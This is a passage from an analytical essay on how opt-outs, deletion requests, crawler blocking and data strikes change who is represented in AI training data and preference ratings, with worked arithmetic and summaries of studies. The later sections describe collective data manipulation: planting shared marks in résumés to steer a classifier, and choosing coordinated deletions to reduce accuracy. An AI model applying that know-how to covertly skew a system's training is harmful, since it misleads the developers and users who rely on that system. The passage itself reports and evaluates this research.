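| The same, with both groups counted equally | 80% to 20% | 30% to 70% | 55% |

A now wins by 40 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind. This is consistent with the participation property, because B's supporters would have done better to stay. The property does not guarantee that the result will represent them after they leave.

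The developer can see that the first group has shrunk and can count each remaining member twice. This restores B as the winner, with 55 votes to 45, but doesn't restore its original share. Weighting would do that only if the people who left the first group had preferred B at the same rate as those who stayed. Ninety percent of the group preferred B before the withdrawals, but only 80 percent of those who stayed do.

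If 25 members of the first group had left at random, about 90 percent of the rest would still prefer B, and weighting would bring the overall share back to about 60 percent. Statisticians distinguish these cases by whether leaving depends on the missing answer among people in the same group. If it does, no one can tell from the remaining ratings how large the error is.

The missing five points can have a large effect on the trained model. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, a model trained on a 60 percent share would give B about 98 percent of the time, and one trained on a 55 percent share about 88 percent. Without correction for the withdrawals, the model would give B only about 21 percent of the time.

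### Four ways to correct for absence

More detailed weighting might close the gap. Perhaps the people who left the first group were mostly religious, and religious members were more likely to prefer B. If the developer knows everyone's religion, it can weight religious and non-religious members separately. But collecting such sensitive information could drive more raters away.

Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer people. In the example, 75 people remain, but the uneven weights make their answers about as informative as those of 67 people counted equally. If only one member of the first group had stayed, her answer would count 50 times, and a careless click could decide the result. If no one in that group had stayed, weighting could not represent the group at all.

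Weighting also can't recover information that the comparisons never recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Adjusting for income would give poorer students their proper share of the votes, but it wouldn't show that the information matters enormously to them and only slightly inconveniences everyone else.

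A developer can calculate bounds on B's support instead of guessing what the missing people prefer. B has 35 percent of the original 100 people if all 25 missing people prefer A, and 60 percent if they all prefer B. Because this range includes 50 percent, the remaining ratings alone can't show which option won. In a two-way choice, the winner is certain only if its lead is larger than the number of missing people.

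A plausible assumption can narrow the range. Suppose the developer has reason to think that those who left the first group are at least as likely to prefer B as those who stayed. Then at least 20 of the 25 prefer B, and B's share is between 55 and 60 percent. Bounds don't determine which single model to train, but the developer could use them to find questions where either answer might have won, and train the model to present both.

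Sometimes the developer can contact ten of the 25 leavers at random and ask them the one question. If all ten answer and prefer B, the best estimate for B returns to 60 percent. But if only five answer, all for B, the other five could still prefer A, and B's share could be anywhere from 47.5 to 60 percent, even before allowing for chance in who was contacted. A follow-up also bothers people who have already refused once. Asking people why they are leaving as they leave may be less intrusive and could reveal whether their reasons are related to their preferences.

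A model could also predict what the missing people would have chosen. This is the easiest remedy, and some evidence suggests it can work. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of raters they had not learned from nearly as well as those of raters they had, but none of the new raters had been left out because of their opinions.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested a more personal approach in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer a social survey in each person's place. The model predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Given only basic demographic facts, it scored about 71 percent. The more accurate version needs a long interview, which someone who refuses to rate a few answers is unlikely to give.

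Simulated groups can also be too uniform. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as Americans with particular characteristics. Its average ratings of political and social groups were close to those in real surveys, but the simulated people's answers varied too little, and small changes in the prompt altered the results. A stand-in that gives everyone in a group the typical opinion misrepresents the members who don't hold it. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may do better.

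A model that learns about the first group only from the 25 members who stayed will predict that 80 percent of the leavers prefer B, however capable it is. That brings the total to 55 percent, the same as weighting. To do better, the model needs other evidence about the leavers, such as what they wrote online, and they may have refused to let the developer use that too.

Errors don't cancel out either. Suppose a model predicts each person's choice correctly 70 percent of the time. All 25 leavers prefer B, so every mistake counts for A. On average the model would assign 17.5 of them to B, bringing B's total to 52.5 percent. In a random sample, mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out.

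### Does a prediction override the refusal?

Someone who refuses to share her views on death may be dismayed to learn that a company used a machine to guess them. A guess about her in particular may also be personal data. If this objection holds, the developer should leave her missing answers blank.

But leaving out the missing preferences is not neutral. If the developer drops the 25 missing people and trains on the remaining data, B's share is 46.7 percent. The developer would get the same share by assuming that the missing people split between A and B in the same proportion as everyone who stayed, which is a worse guess than any of the others. The developer could truthfully say that the result describes only those who took part, but the model will still answer questions from the families of people who didn't, and others will have decided what it tells them.

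The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate weighting from individual prediction. Suppose the developer knows from a census that the two groups are equally large, and weights the remaining raters accordingly. This weighting uses none of the nurse's data, and the result is the same as if nobody had ever asked her to take part, so it respects both non-use and non-influence. A simulation built from her old ratings or her blog respects neither principle. A developer can therefore reasonably correct for missing groups without permission from each person who left, but it should not simulate someone who refused.

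Even a careful group estimate can misrepresent people who refuse to take part. Suppose 15 of the 25 people left because they think a chatbot shouldn't advise families about ending treatment at all. They preferred B to A when the developer offered only those two, but they wanted neither. Recording them as votes for B would count their objection as support for a product they reject, and testing how well the model predicts choices between A and B would not reveal the mistake. The developer could include "the chatbot should not answer this" among the options from the start, which might also persuade some of them to stay.

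## Measuring who is left after people opt out

A developer can correct for missing people only if it knows something about who they are. This is fairly easy for websites, because anyone can read a robots.txt file, but only the companies can see who has switched off training, asked for deletion or withdrawn ratings.

Suppose many hospice nurses block AI crawlers but few sellers of miracle cures do. An auditor can make three comparisons to find out whether this matters.

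| Comparison | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People or sites that leave with those that stay | Some groups refuse more often than others | Whether the refusals removed anything, since copies may remain |
| The data before and after | The mix of material has changed | Why it changed |
| Models trained on each version of the data | The missing data changes what a model does | Whether bigger models and other tests would give the same result |

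Comparing models is the most informative, but only if the two datasets differ in nothing except the refusals.

### Which news sites refuse

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million websites that Google Chrome users visit most. In September 2025, 10.6 percent of these sites barred OpenAI's GPTBot completely. The rate was 25.2 percent among the top thousand sites and 4.0 percent among shopping sites.

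They also examined 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating organisation, had judged for political lean and accuracy. Overall, 34.2 percent blocked GPTBot, but the rate varied greatly between groups.

| Type of outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
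| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Suppose a dataset held equal amounts of text from neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and each block removed all of an outlet's text. The neutral share would fall from 33 to 19 percent, while the left-leaning share would rise to 37 percent and the right-leaning share to 44 percent.

The political pattern changes when the researchers classify sites by their readers. They used older scores for about 15,200 websites, based on how often registered Democrats and Republicans had shared links to each one on Twitter. Of the sites with a fairly balanced audience, 18.5 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of those that mostly Democrats shared and 7.0 percent of those that mostly Republicans shared. On this measure, blocking disproportionately removes sites with balanced audiences and affects the two partisan groups almost equally. The gap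 between balanced sites and the rest seems to be new. In September 2022, before most AI crawlers had names, 2.6 percent of balanced sites and 3.0 percent of the others blocked Common Crawl's CCBot.

A second study found a similar divide between accurate and inaccurate sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from the same organisation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23 percent for reputable sites and 4.6 percent for misinformation sites.

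Reputable sites tend to be more popular, and popular sites probably have more staff to maintain such files. That can't be the whole explanation, because 10 of the 14 misinformation sites the researchers could check among the web's 10,000 most popular sites also didn't fully block any AI crawler. But the researchers didn't separate the effects of an outlet's size, its business model and the value of its articles. A newspaper that hopes to sell OpenAI a licence has a reason to block GPTBot regardless of how accurate or politically neutral its articles are.

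The gap between reputable and misinformation sites also depends on where researchers look for refusals. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the misinformation sites refused the request. The rates were 16.9 and 9.8 percent when they counted only sites that refused both ClaudeBot and another Anthropic crawler name. An audit that reads only robots.txt therefore makes misinformation sites look more open than they are. It also misses refusals written in ordinary language. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit of C4, another dataset made from Common Crawl, in which terms of service restricted 45 percent of the text and robots.txt only about 5 percent.

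### What changed in the training data

To see whether the blocking had changed what developers can train on, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl.

| Source of the text | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| Strongly partisan outlets on the right | 19.3% | 24.8% |
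| Strongly partisan outlets on the left | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Sites with a strongly partisan audience, left and right together | 27.7% | 31.0% |

The rows seem to be shares of different totals, and the last one uses the Twitter scores, so they can't be added together. The paper's closing discussion also gives much larger changes for what appear to be the same measures. There, the share of partisan sites rises by 54.6 percent on the left and 43.5 percent on the right from before 2023 to after it, and the share of balanced sites falls by 11.3 percent. All the figures show the same direction of change, but the size of the change is uncertain.

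These results also don't prove that blocking caused the change, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that they don't infer this. The 2020 release is too early to be a clean starting point because it came out about three years before GPTBot. In five years, outlets open, close and put articles behind paywalls, and Common Crawl visits a different selection of pages each time. FineWeb also uses pages collected by CCBot, so a newspaper that blocks only GPTBot stays in it.

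A rough calculation shows how much blocking could explain. Take the 2020 mix of 27.7 percent partisan and 72.3 percent balanced text, and remove 7.15 percent of the partisan text and 18.5 percent of the balanced text, in line with the blocking rates for GPTBot. (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a similar pattern for CCBot.) The partisan share becomes

(27.7 × 0.9285) / (27.7 × 0.9285 + 72.3 × 0.815) = 30.4%

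which is close to the 31.0 percent they found. Blocking is therefore big enough to account for most of that rise, if sites that block supply about as much text as sites that don't. It is far too small to explain rises of 43.5 or 54.6 percent. A better test would follow the same websites month by month, and compare those that started blocking CCBot with similar sites that didn't.

The researchers also expected that the data might become less educational, because many good sources now block crawlers. More than 20 percent of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's most educational pages, came from pages whose domains had barred Common Crawl's crawler from them by August 2025. But the quality of FineWeb as a whole did not fall. The researchers scored 10,000 passages from each release since 2015 on a scale from 0 to 5, using the model that had selected FineWeb-Edu. The share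 of text scoring at least 3 rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since then.

This is reassuring about the supply of clear explanations but not about values, because a clear, well-organised essay can score highly for educational quality and still present only one side of the debate on assisted dying. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for differences in slant by comparing five million sentences each from left-wing, right-wing and balanced sites. Near the word "immigrant", "detention" was unusually common on left-wing sites and "illegal" on right-wing sites.

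If texts supporting and opposing a policy replace neutral texts in equal amounts, the average position will not show the change. Suppose 20 percent of the texts support the policy, 60 percent are neutral and 20 percent oppose it, and after the opt-outs the split is 30, 40 and 30. The average position is the same, but the neutral share has fallen by a third. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the whole distribution before and after the opt-outs.

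### Training models with and without the opted-out sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of changes over time by comparing FineWeb-Edu with a copy of it that left out the pages AI crawlers could no longer visit under the sites' robots.txt rules of January 2025. The copy was 8 percent smaller. Its mix of topics and formats was nearly the same, with slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogs, so the nurse's blog would carry a little more weight if large publishers left and she stayed.

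They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, using 100 billion tokens both times. They call the performance difference between the two models the data compliance gap. To see what would happen if refusals spread, they trained a third model on a version that also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4 percent of the text.

| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
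|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6 |

The gap is practically zero. The model trained without the opted-out sites has the highest average, but only because of one common-sense test, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. On the other nine tests together, it was about 0.3 points behind the model trained on everything. Each score comes from a single model, and differences this small could easily be chance.

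On narrower tests, however, the model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues also used a method that needs less computing, and it showed the clearest effect in medicine. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites, then continued its training with and without nine large medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central. Adding these sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. After a much shorter training run, only the score on health and science claims rose.

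News may have mattered so little because other sites repeat it. Fan and colleagues searched for passages of 50 words or word pieces that matched articles on the New York Times website. They found matches in 0.354 percent of documents in the full dataset and 0.267 percent after the filtering, often because a blog had republished the article. So comparing the sites that refuse with those that stay can suggest a large loss even when much of the content remains in the data.

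Nearly all of these tests have right answers, so they measure knowledge and reasoning rather than values. Two models can answer questions about morphine's effects equally well and still give different answers on whether a family should stop treatment. A researcher could test for such differences by giving both models the stance questions from *Value Drifts*. Ideally, the researcher would give both models the same post-training and train several models per dataset to average out chance differences. Larger models would also help, since Fan and colleagues warn that theirs may have been too small to learn much from the extra data.

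### Changing which raters count

An experiment on ratings comes closer to measuring values. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records people's preferences among chatbot answers and their backgrounds. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all the comparisons. They trained a second copy on comparisons from only 145 raters, drawn by lot so that the panel roughly matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status and employment. They trained a third on everyone's comparisons, but weighted each rater by their chance of getting onto such a panel.

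The models were tested against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, then ranked the models' answers. It ranked the panel model above the model trained on everyone 61.8 percent of the time, and the weighted model above the model trained on everyone 52.0 percent of the time. Who remains in the data can therefore noticeably change a model's behaviour, even though the panel supplied only a tenth of the training comparisons.

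It is less clear that matching the population caused the gain. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting gives the same training target as averaging over all the panels they could have drawn. If representativeness explained the gain, the weighted model should therefore have done about as well as the panel model. They drew only one panel, and those 145 people, only 56 of whom were recorded as being in the United States, may have suited the test by chance. The panel and weighted models also removed the extra influence that the ordinary model gave to raters who made more comparisons. A model judged the results, and it may favour well-written answers as much as answers that follow the public's principles.

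The researchers decided whose ratings to drop, so the experiment also doesn't test opting out. A developer could test that by letting raters withdraw, retraining the model without their ratings, and asking the retrained model and a saved copy of the original the same questions.

### Who asks for deletion

It would help to know what kinds of people withdraw. In *Delete My Account*, Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023) wanted to simulate the effect of GDPR erasure requests on AI models, but found no research on how use of the right to erasure varies with people's background. They could only guess. Women and members of marginalised groups might delete data to protect themselves from harassment, richer people because they know their rights or have more to hide, and skilled users of technology because they understand the risks.

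Other surveys give some idea of how many people use their data rights, but not of who those people are. According to *SoK: The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (2023), a review of research on data rights, one study found that before the GDPR took effect, about 40 percent of people said they would definitely use the right to deletion. One and two years later, only about 15 percent had. In another survey, 70 percent of Europeans had never asked for data to be deleted. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) reports a survey of 400 people about the right of access. Nearly 72 percent knew of the right and 29.2 percent had used it, about half of them out of curiosity. People can ask for a copy of their data without wanting any of it removed, so these users may differ from those who request deletion.

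There is some indirect evidence about the backgrounds of people who opt out. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work suggesting that wealthy and highly educated people are more likely to have their data removed. Dam and colleagues cite a company survey in which most people who actively protected their privacy were between 18 and 44. Neither finding shows who would ask an AI developer to delete their chats.

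A developer could survey random samples of the people who have requested deletion and the people who haven't. But it would be asking the first group for personal details soon after they had asked it to delete their data. The people in that group who agreed to answer might also be the least determined to opt out.

### Simulating a skewed departure

Without such evidence, researchers have tried different assumptions. Dam and colleagues used four datasets of 830 to 30,162 records, on tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They deleted growing shares of the records, making some groups two, three or more times as likely to be deleted as others, and retrained the models each time. When they deleted up to about 20 percent of the records, the skew made little difference to accuracy on average. It mattered most when deletion depended on the outcome the model was predicting,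 for instance when high earners were more likely to leave a dataset about earnings.

The result offers limited reassurance because these departures were only mildly skewed. Suppose two groups are the same size, 20 percent of all records disappear, and members of one group are twice as likely to leave. That group loses 26.7 percent of its records and the other loses 13.3 percent, so the first group's share of the data falls from 50 to 45.8 percent. By contrast, neutral news outlets were 14 times as likely to block GPTBot as right-leaning ones.

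Zhang and colleagues tried a much stronger skew. They deleted half the records of either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, such as men or women in the data on earnings, and measured whether the retrained model treated the groups differently. One of their measures is

disparate impact = share of the disadvantaged group with a favourable prediction / share of the advantaged group with one

so if a model predicts high earnings for 15 percent of women and 30 percent of men, the value is 0.5, and equal treatment gives 1. After ordinary retraining, this and three other fairness measures changed only weakly. Accuracy changed by less than 5 percent.

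In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) warn that if members of a minority delete their data, a model may serve that minority worse, which gives the remaining members a reason to leave too. They simulated the deletions but not people's reactions, so this feedback loop is plausible but they did not test it. In one of their datasets, the minority made up 10 percent of the records, and deleting that many left almost no minority data to learn from. Yet with several standard unlearning methods, measured fairness on this dataset improved as minority records were deleted. They suggest that removing unusual records can make a model more consistent.

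That result shows why such fairness scores are a poor guide to whether a group still has a say. A model can predict women's earnings from data that is mostly about men, because jobs and education affect both in similar ways, and anyone can check the predictions against real earnings. A model's advice to a family on ending treatment has no such fact to be checked against. If the model learns its stance from the balance of opinion in the data, losing half of one group's opinions directly changes what it learns. All three simulations also used small prediction models trained on tables of personal details, which are very different from a chatbot's training text.

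### Who supplies the ratings

Preference data was already lopsided before anyone withdrew. In an early case, InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, and the work is still organized in a similar way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, who work inside managed production systems. It argues that these conditions could affect which answers people choose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) attributes the shortage of datasets with representative or diverse raters to high costs and reliance on crowdworkers.

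Representativeness and diversity are different aims. A panel with five people from each of 20 countries would be diverse, but it would give Iceland as much weight as India. A panel of 100 drawn in proportion to population would be more representative, but it would probably include no Icelanders. An auditor has to know which aim the developer had before judging whether withdrawals have kept the panel from meeting it.

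Studies that set out to include more people also have limits. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reviews several of these studies. PRISM recruited 1,500 English speakers, and the project that produced the 75 principles consulted about 1,000 Americans. One newer effort is collecting views from around 15,000 people in five countries, while another held discussions with 44. Taking part doesn't guarantee influence, since Anthropic adopted only one of the principles from the American consultation in its later models.

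The answers in a dataset may not reflect people's own views. Peter and Devlin cite research in which annotators under pressure to meet quality targets gave the answers they thought the client wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues add in a position paper that people often answer questions about values without a settled opinion. Removing inconsistent annotators moved the average ratings in their data by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the nurse withdraws carefully considered ratings and a rushed colleague leaves his in, a headcount will record the loss of one person but not the loss in quality.

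The make-up of the pool may matter little on some questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose the better action in everyday situations, with ten people judging each one. Raters from different demographic groups favoured the traits being studied at similar rates. This is good evidence against assuming that every missing group would have changed the result. But groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular situations, in ways that cancel out overall. We also can't infer from this result how much the pool matters on questions such as assisted dying, where religious and secular people are known to differ.

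### Whose opinions the models reflect

Researchers also give models the same surveys as people, because the make-up of a rater pool doesn't by itself show whose views a finished model expresses. Shibani Santurkar and others did this with American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The models' answers differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models trained with human feedback leaned to the left, and people over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst. The nurse would notice those two groups, which include many of the people who have most recently faced the decisions she writes about.

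Peter and Devlin cite 2023 research finding that models mostly reflect Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They argue that training on preferences makes this worse by narrowing the range of answers a model gives. Both findings concern models now several generations old. Developers have since changed their training methods and written long documents about values, so an auditor would need to repeat the surveys on current models before saying whom they match.

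A mismatch also can't show why a group's views are missing. Widowed people may have refused to contribute, but it is more likely that few of them worked as raters.

### Refusing and never being asked

A dataset has the same gap whether someone withdrew her ratings or no developer ever invited her to give any. The records that would distinguish the two cases come from different stages of the process.

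| Why a person's preferences are missing | Example | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | She doesn't speak English, and the study recruited only English speakers | The recruitment rules, compared with the population |
| She declined | She read the invitation and closed it | A count of invitations and refusals |
| She withdrew | She asked the developer to delete her 300 ratings | A log of withdrawals, without the deleted answers |
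| The developer dropped her | A filter classed her answers as inconsistent | The filter's rules, and whom it removed |
| She hid her own view | She chose what she thought the client wanted | A repeat of some questions with no effect on her pay |

Suppose a developer wants its model to reflect a town of 1,000 adults. It invites 50 of them, ten decline and five withdraw later, which leaves 35. The opt-out rate is 30 percent, which might be worth investigating, but the developer never invited 950 of the 965 people missing from the data. If the model neglects the town's older residents, the developer should first check whom it invited before blaming the 15 who opted out. It can still invite the other 950 without pressing anyone who has already refused.

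Websites have the opposite problem, because their pages stay in the data unless the site opts out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could count the right-leaning outlets that blocked GPTBot, but they couldn't tell how many of the other 95.9 percent had chosen to allow it.

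## Withholding data as a group

In an earlier example, 3,000 of 5,000 texts favoured comfort care for a dying parent, and deleting the nurse's text lowered that share by 0.008 percentage points. If 1,000 of the 3,000 writers withdrew their texts together, the share would fall from 60 to 50 percent, and the model would no longer favour either side. A group can also remove something that no member could remove alone. If the nurse's post is on four sites and she blocks only her own copy, a crawl still has an 88 percent chance of finding another. If the owners of all four sites block the crawler and it complies with the blocks, it won't find any of the copies.

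### Data strikes

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have over technology companies because the companies depend on their data. A group can use this power by harming a company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data so that the company has less of it. Deleting old data works only if the company then retrains or discards the models trained on it, so it depends on regulators in a way that withholding new data does not.

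The number of people who join a data strike doesn't reliably predict its effect. Each additional piece of data usually improves a model less than the last, so a company may hardly notice if a random tenth of its users leave. Vincent and colleagues suggest targeted strikes instead, which might worsen a service's recommendations for one genre of film or recruit its most active users. For a chatbot, losing a few hundred hospice nurses might matter more than losing many thousands of people who write about football.

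Some people seem interested in withholding their data as a group. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, half of the respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's products in protest, and 30 percent were already doing so. But stopping use doesn't delete the data a company already has. Vincent and colleagues also cite a study of the dating app Grindr, in which most people who uninstalled the app did not try to close their accounts or erase their personal information.

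### How a small group can outnumber everyone else

Groups can also change their data instead of withholding it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study groups whose members all alter their data by an agreed rule so that a company's model learns something the group wants. For example, freelancers might put the same unusual mark in their résumés, hoping the model will learn to connect it with a sought-after skill.

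The main result gives a minimum for the group's success. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it in a form that, for a model that fits its training data perfectly, becomes

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · q · Δ

Here S is the share of marked cases in which the model gives the answer the group wants, and α is the group's share of the data. The mark appears in everyone else's data with frequency q, and Δ is how much more strongly that data supports a different answer when the mark is present.

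Suppose 100 of 100,000 résumés belong to the group, so α is 0.1 percent. The mark appears in one in 10,000 of the other résumés, and Δ has its highest value, 1. There are then 100 marked résumés from the group and about ten from outsiders, and the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 90 percent. If 5 percent of outsiders used the mark, about 5,000 of their résumés would carry it, and the formula would not guarantee any success.

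Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés, using a small language model that labels each one with skills. When group members could change both the text and the skill labels, they could reliably control the model's output by altering fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill, and they still couldn't consistently make that skill the model's first choice.

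Members also have to follow their instructions. In similar experiments by Karan and colleagues, mistakes in both the text and labels cut a group's success rate from nearly 100 percent to below 60 percent. A group with 0.25 percent of the data and a 10 percent error rate did better than one twice its size with a 40 percent error rate.

A data strike can't use this mechanism, because people who withhold their data add no mark for the model to learn. They can only weaken patterns already in the data, and everyone else's data may preserve those patterns. So the résumé results are not evidence that a boycott by 0.5 percent of contributors would have a comparable effect.

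### Choosing what to delete

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, study how much a limited number of deletion requests can reduce a model's accuracy, depending on what the people making them know. They assume the worst case, in which people choose their requests to reduce accuracy as much as possible, although most people who ask for deletion don't have this aim.

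Cianfarani and Cohen distinguish between individuals and collectives that request deletion of their data. Individual requesters decide separately, knowing only their own data and what the model reveals, like patients in a medical study who can't contact one another. Collective requesters can use knowledge of the whole training set. They imagine, for example, a guild of romance novelists whose members vote on whether they will all request deletion.

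Deletion requests can also be fixed or adaptive. People who make fixed requests decide on all of them after seeing the first model. People who make adaptive requests can decide as they see how the model changes when others delete their data. Suppose a chatbot doesn't reveal anything about a woman until other people's deletions have changed it. She can then ask for her own data to be deleted if the developer still accepts requests, but not if it has already published the final model.

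The proofs use a very simple kind of learning. The data covers several topics, each with one correct yes-or-no answer, and the model memorises every answer it sees. Deleting a record has no effect until the last record on its topic is gone. The model then guesses and is right half the time. Requesters therefore have to decide which topics they can remove completely with the deletions they have.

Take two equally common topics, each with about 5,000 records, and allow 5,000 deletions. The exact numbers vary by chance, so each topic has roughly a one-half chance of being small enough to remove. A collective requester can see which topic is smaller and fails only if both are too large, so it succeeds three-quarters of the time. Individual requesters have to guess which topic to attack and succeed half the time. Removing a topic raises the model's error rate by 25 percentage points, because the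 topic makes up half of all questions and the model now gets half of those wrong. The expected damage is therefore

collective: 3/4 × 25 = 18.75 points

individual: 1/2 × 25 = 12.5 points

which is a ratio of 1.5. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that the ratio comes as close to 1.5 as one likes when the dataset is large enough.

| Comparison | Advantage proved in the simple setting |
|---|---|
| Collective over individual, fixed requests | Up to at least 1.5 times the damage |
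| Collective over individual, adaptive requests | Up to at least 1.5 times |
| Adaptive over fixed, individual requesters | Up to at least 1.064 times |
| Adaptive over fixed, collective requesters | None, if the developer retrains from scratch |

The last row follows because someone who knows the whole dataset can work out the best set of deletions at the start. Nobody has yet shown how large the other three advantages can be.

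#### The experiments on images

Cianfarani and Cohen then trained image classifiers on 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. Finding the most damaging deletions is impractical in a dataset that large, so they ranked the photographs by Shapley value, which measures how much each one contributes to accuracy.

A Shapley value averages a data point's contribution over all the orders in which the data could be added. Suppose a model scores 50 percent with no data, 70 with Ann's, 60 with Ben's and 75 with both. Ann's data adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 17.5. Ben's adds 10 or 5, so its value is 7.5. The two values sum to the 25 points that the model gains from having both people's data. An exact calculation for 25,000 photographs would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation.

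The researchers deleted 9,000 photographs, or 36 percent, in batches of 1,000 and retrained the classifier after each batch. Random deletion left the classifier 83.2 percent accurate. Deleting the most valuable photographs first reduced accuracy to 81.6 percent when the order was fixed at the start, and to 62.7 percent when the researchers recalculated the photographs' values after each batch.

This large benefit from adapting is consistent with the proof that collective requesters gain nothing by it, because the proof concerns the best possible plan. A Shapley ranking is a rule of thumb that becomes outdated as data is removed. Two similar photographs may both have low values at first because each can replace the other, but once one is removed, the other becomes important.

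The experiments provide less evidence about the benefit of acting collectively. To imitate individual requesters, the researchers estimated each photograph's value from a separate sample of photographs instead of the real training set. Deleting photographs in order of estimated value did less damage than deleting them at random, which the researchers attribute to noise in the estimates.

The result also depended on how the developer removed the data. With SCRUB, one of the approximate unlearning methods described earlier, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all, even after 9,000 deletions in the fixed Shapley order. The researchers suggest that extra training during unlearning helped at first. Another possible reason is that the classifier retained some of what it had learned from the deleted data. If so, a developer could weaken a data strike by using a method that doesn't fully remove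 the data's influence.

A real strike would probably do much less damage than the most harmful one in this study. To match it, organisers would need access to the whole training set, a way to work out the value of every item, and members willing to leave in a set order. The study tested one type of classifier on one collection of photographs, not language models, and it measured accuracy rather than values. Its test of removing data at random is probably a better guide to an ordinary boycott. Removing more than a third of the data this way lowered accuracy by a little over four points.

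### Privacy protection and rival groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a model, and this also limits the influence of groups. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) tested groups that alter their data when a model is trained with a common version of differential privacy. This version caps the adjustment each record can cause during training and adds random noise, which reduces the effect of the group's data. The stricter the privacy, the larger the share of the data the group needed to control.

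The developer gives up accuracy to provide this protection. The table shows the results for one of the caps that Solanki and colleagues tried. A smaller ε means stricter privacy.

| Task | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Skills in résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers' decisions | 82% | 82% | 80% |

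Solanki and colleagues argue that companies can't use privacy to stop a sizeable group without making their own models uncompetitive. Their argument is convincing for the photographs, but a bank might accept a loss of two points. Solanki and colleagues also warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for weakening organised users, though they found no evidence that any has. Members of a group may also want some privacy, because it makes it harder for outsiders to find out who took part.

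The same limit applies to people who leave, so the developer depends less on each contributor, and a strike also has less effect on a model trained this way.

Groups can also reduce each other's success, even if neither knows the other exists. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) found pairs of groups that each succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time when acting alone on a résumé classifier, but whose success could fall to nearly 25 percent when both acted at once.

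Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, prove when to expect such interference. Suppose four groups each control 10 percent of the data. If they use the same mark for the same purpose, they have the strength of one group with 40 percent. If their marks don't overlap, each has only the strength of its own 10 percent. If they use the same mark for different purposes, normally none of them has a guarantee of success. In simulations with four groups of similar size, the average guaranteed success rate was 97 percent when the groups had the same purpose and close to zero when their purposes differed.

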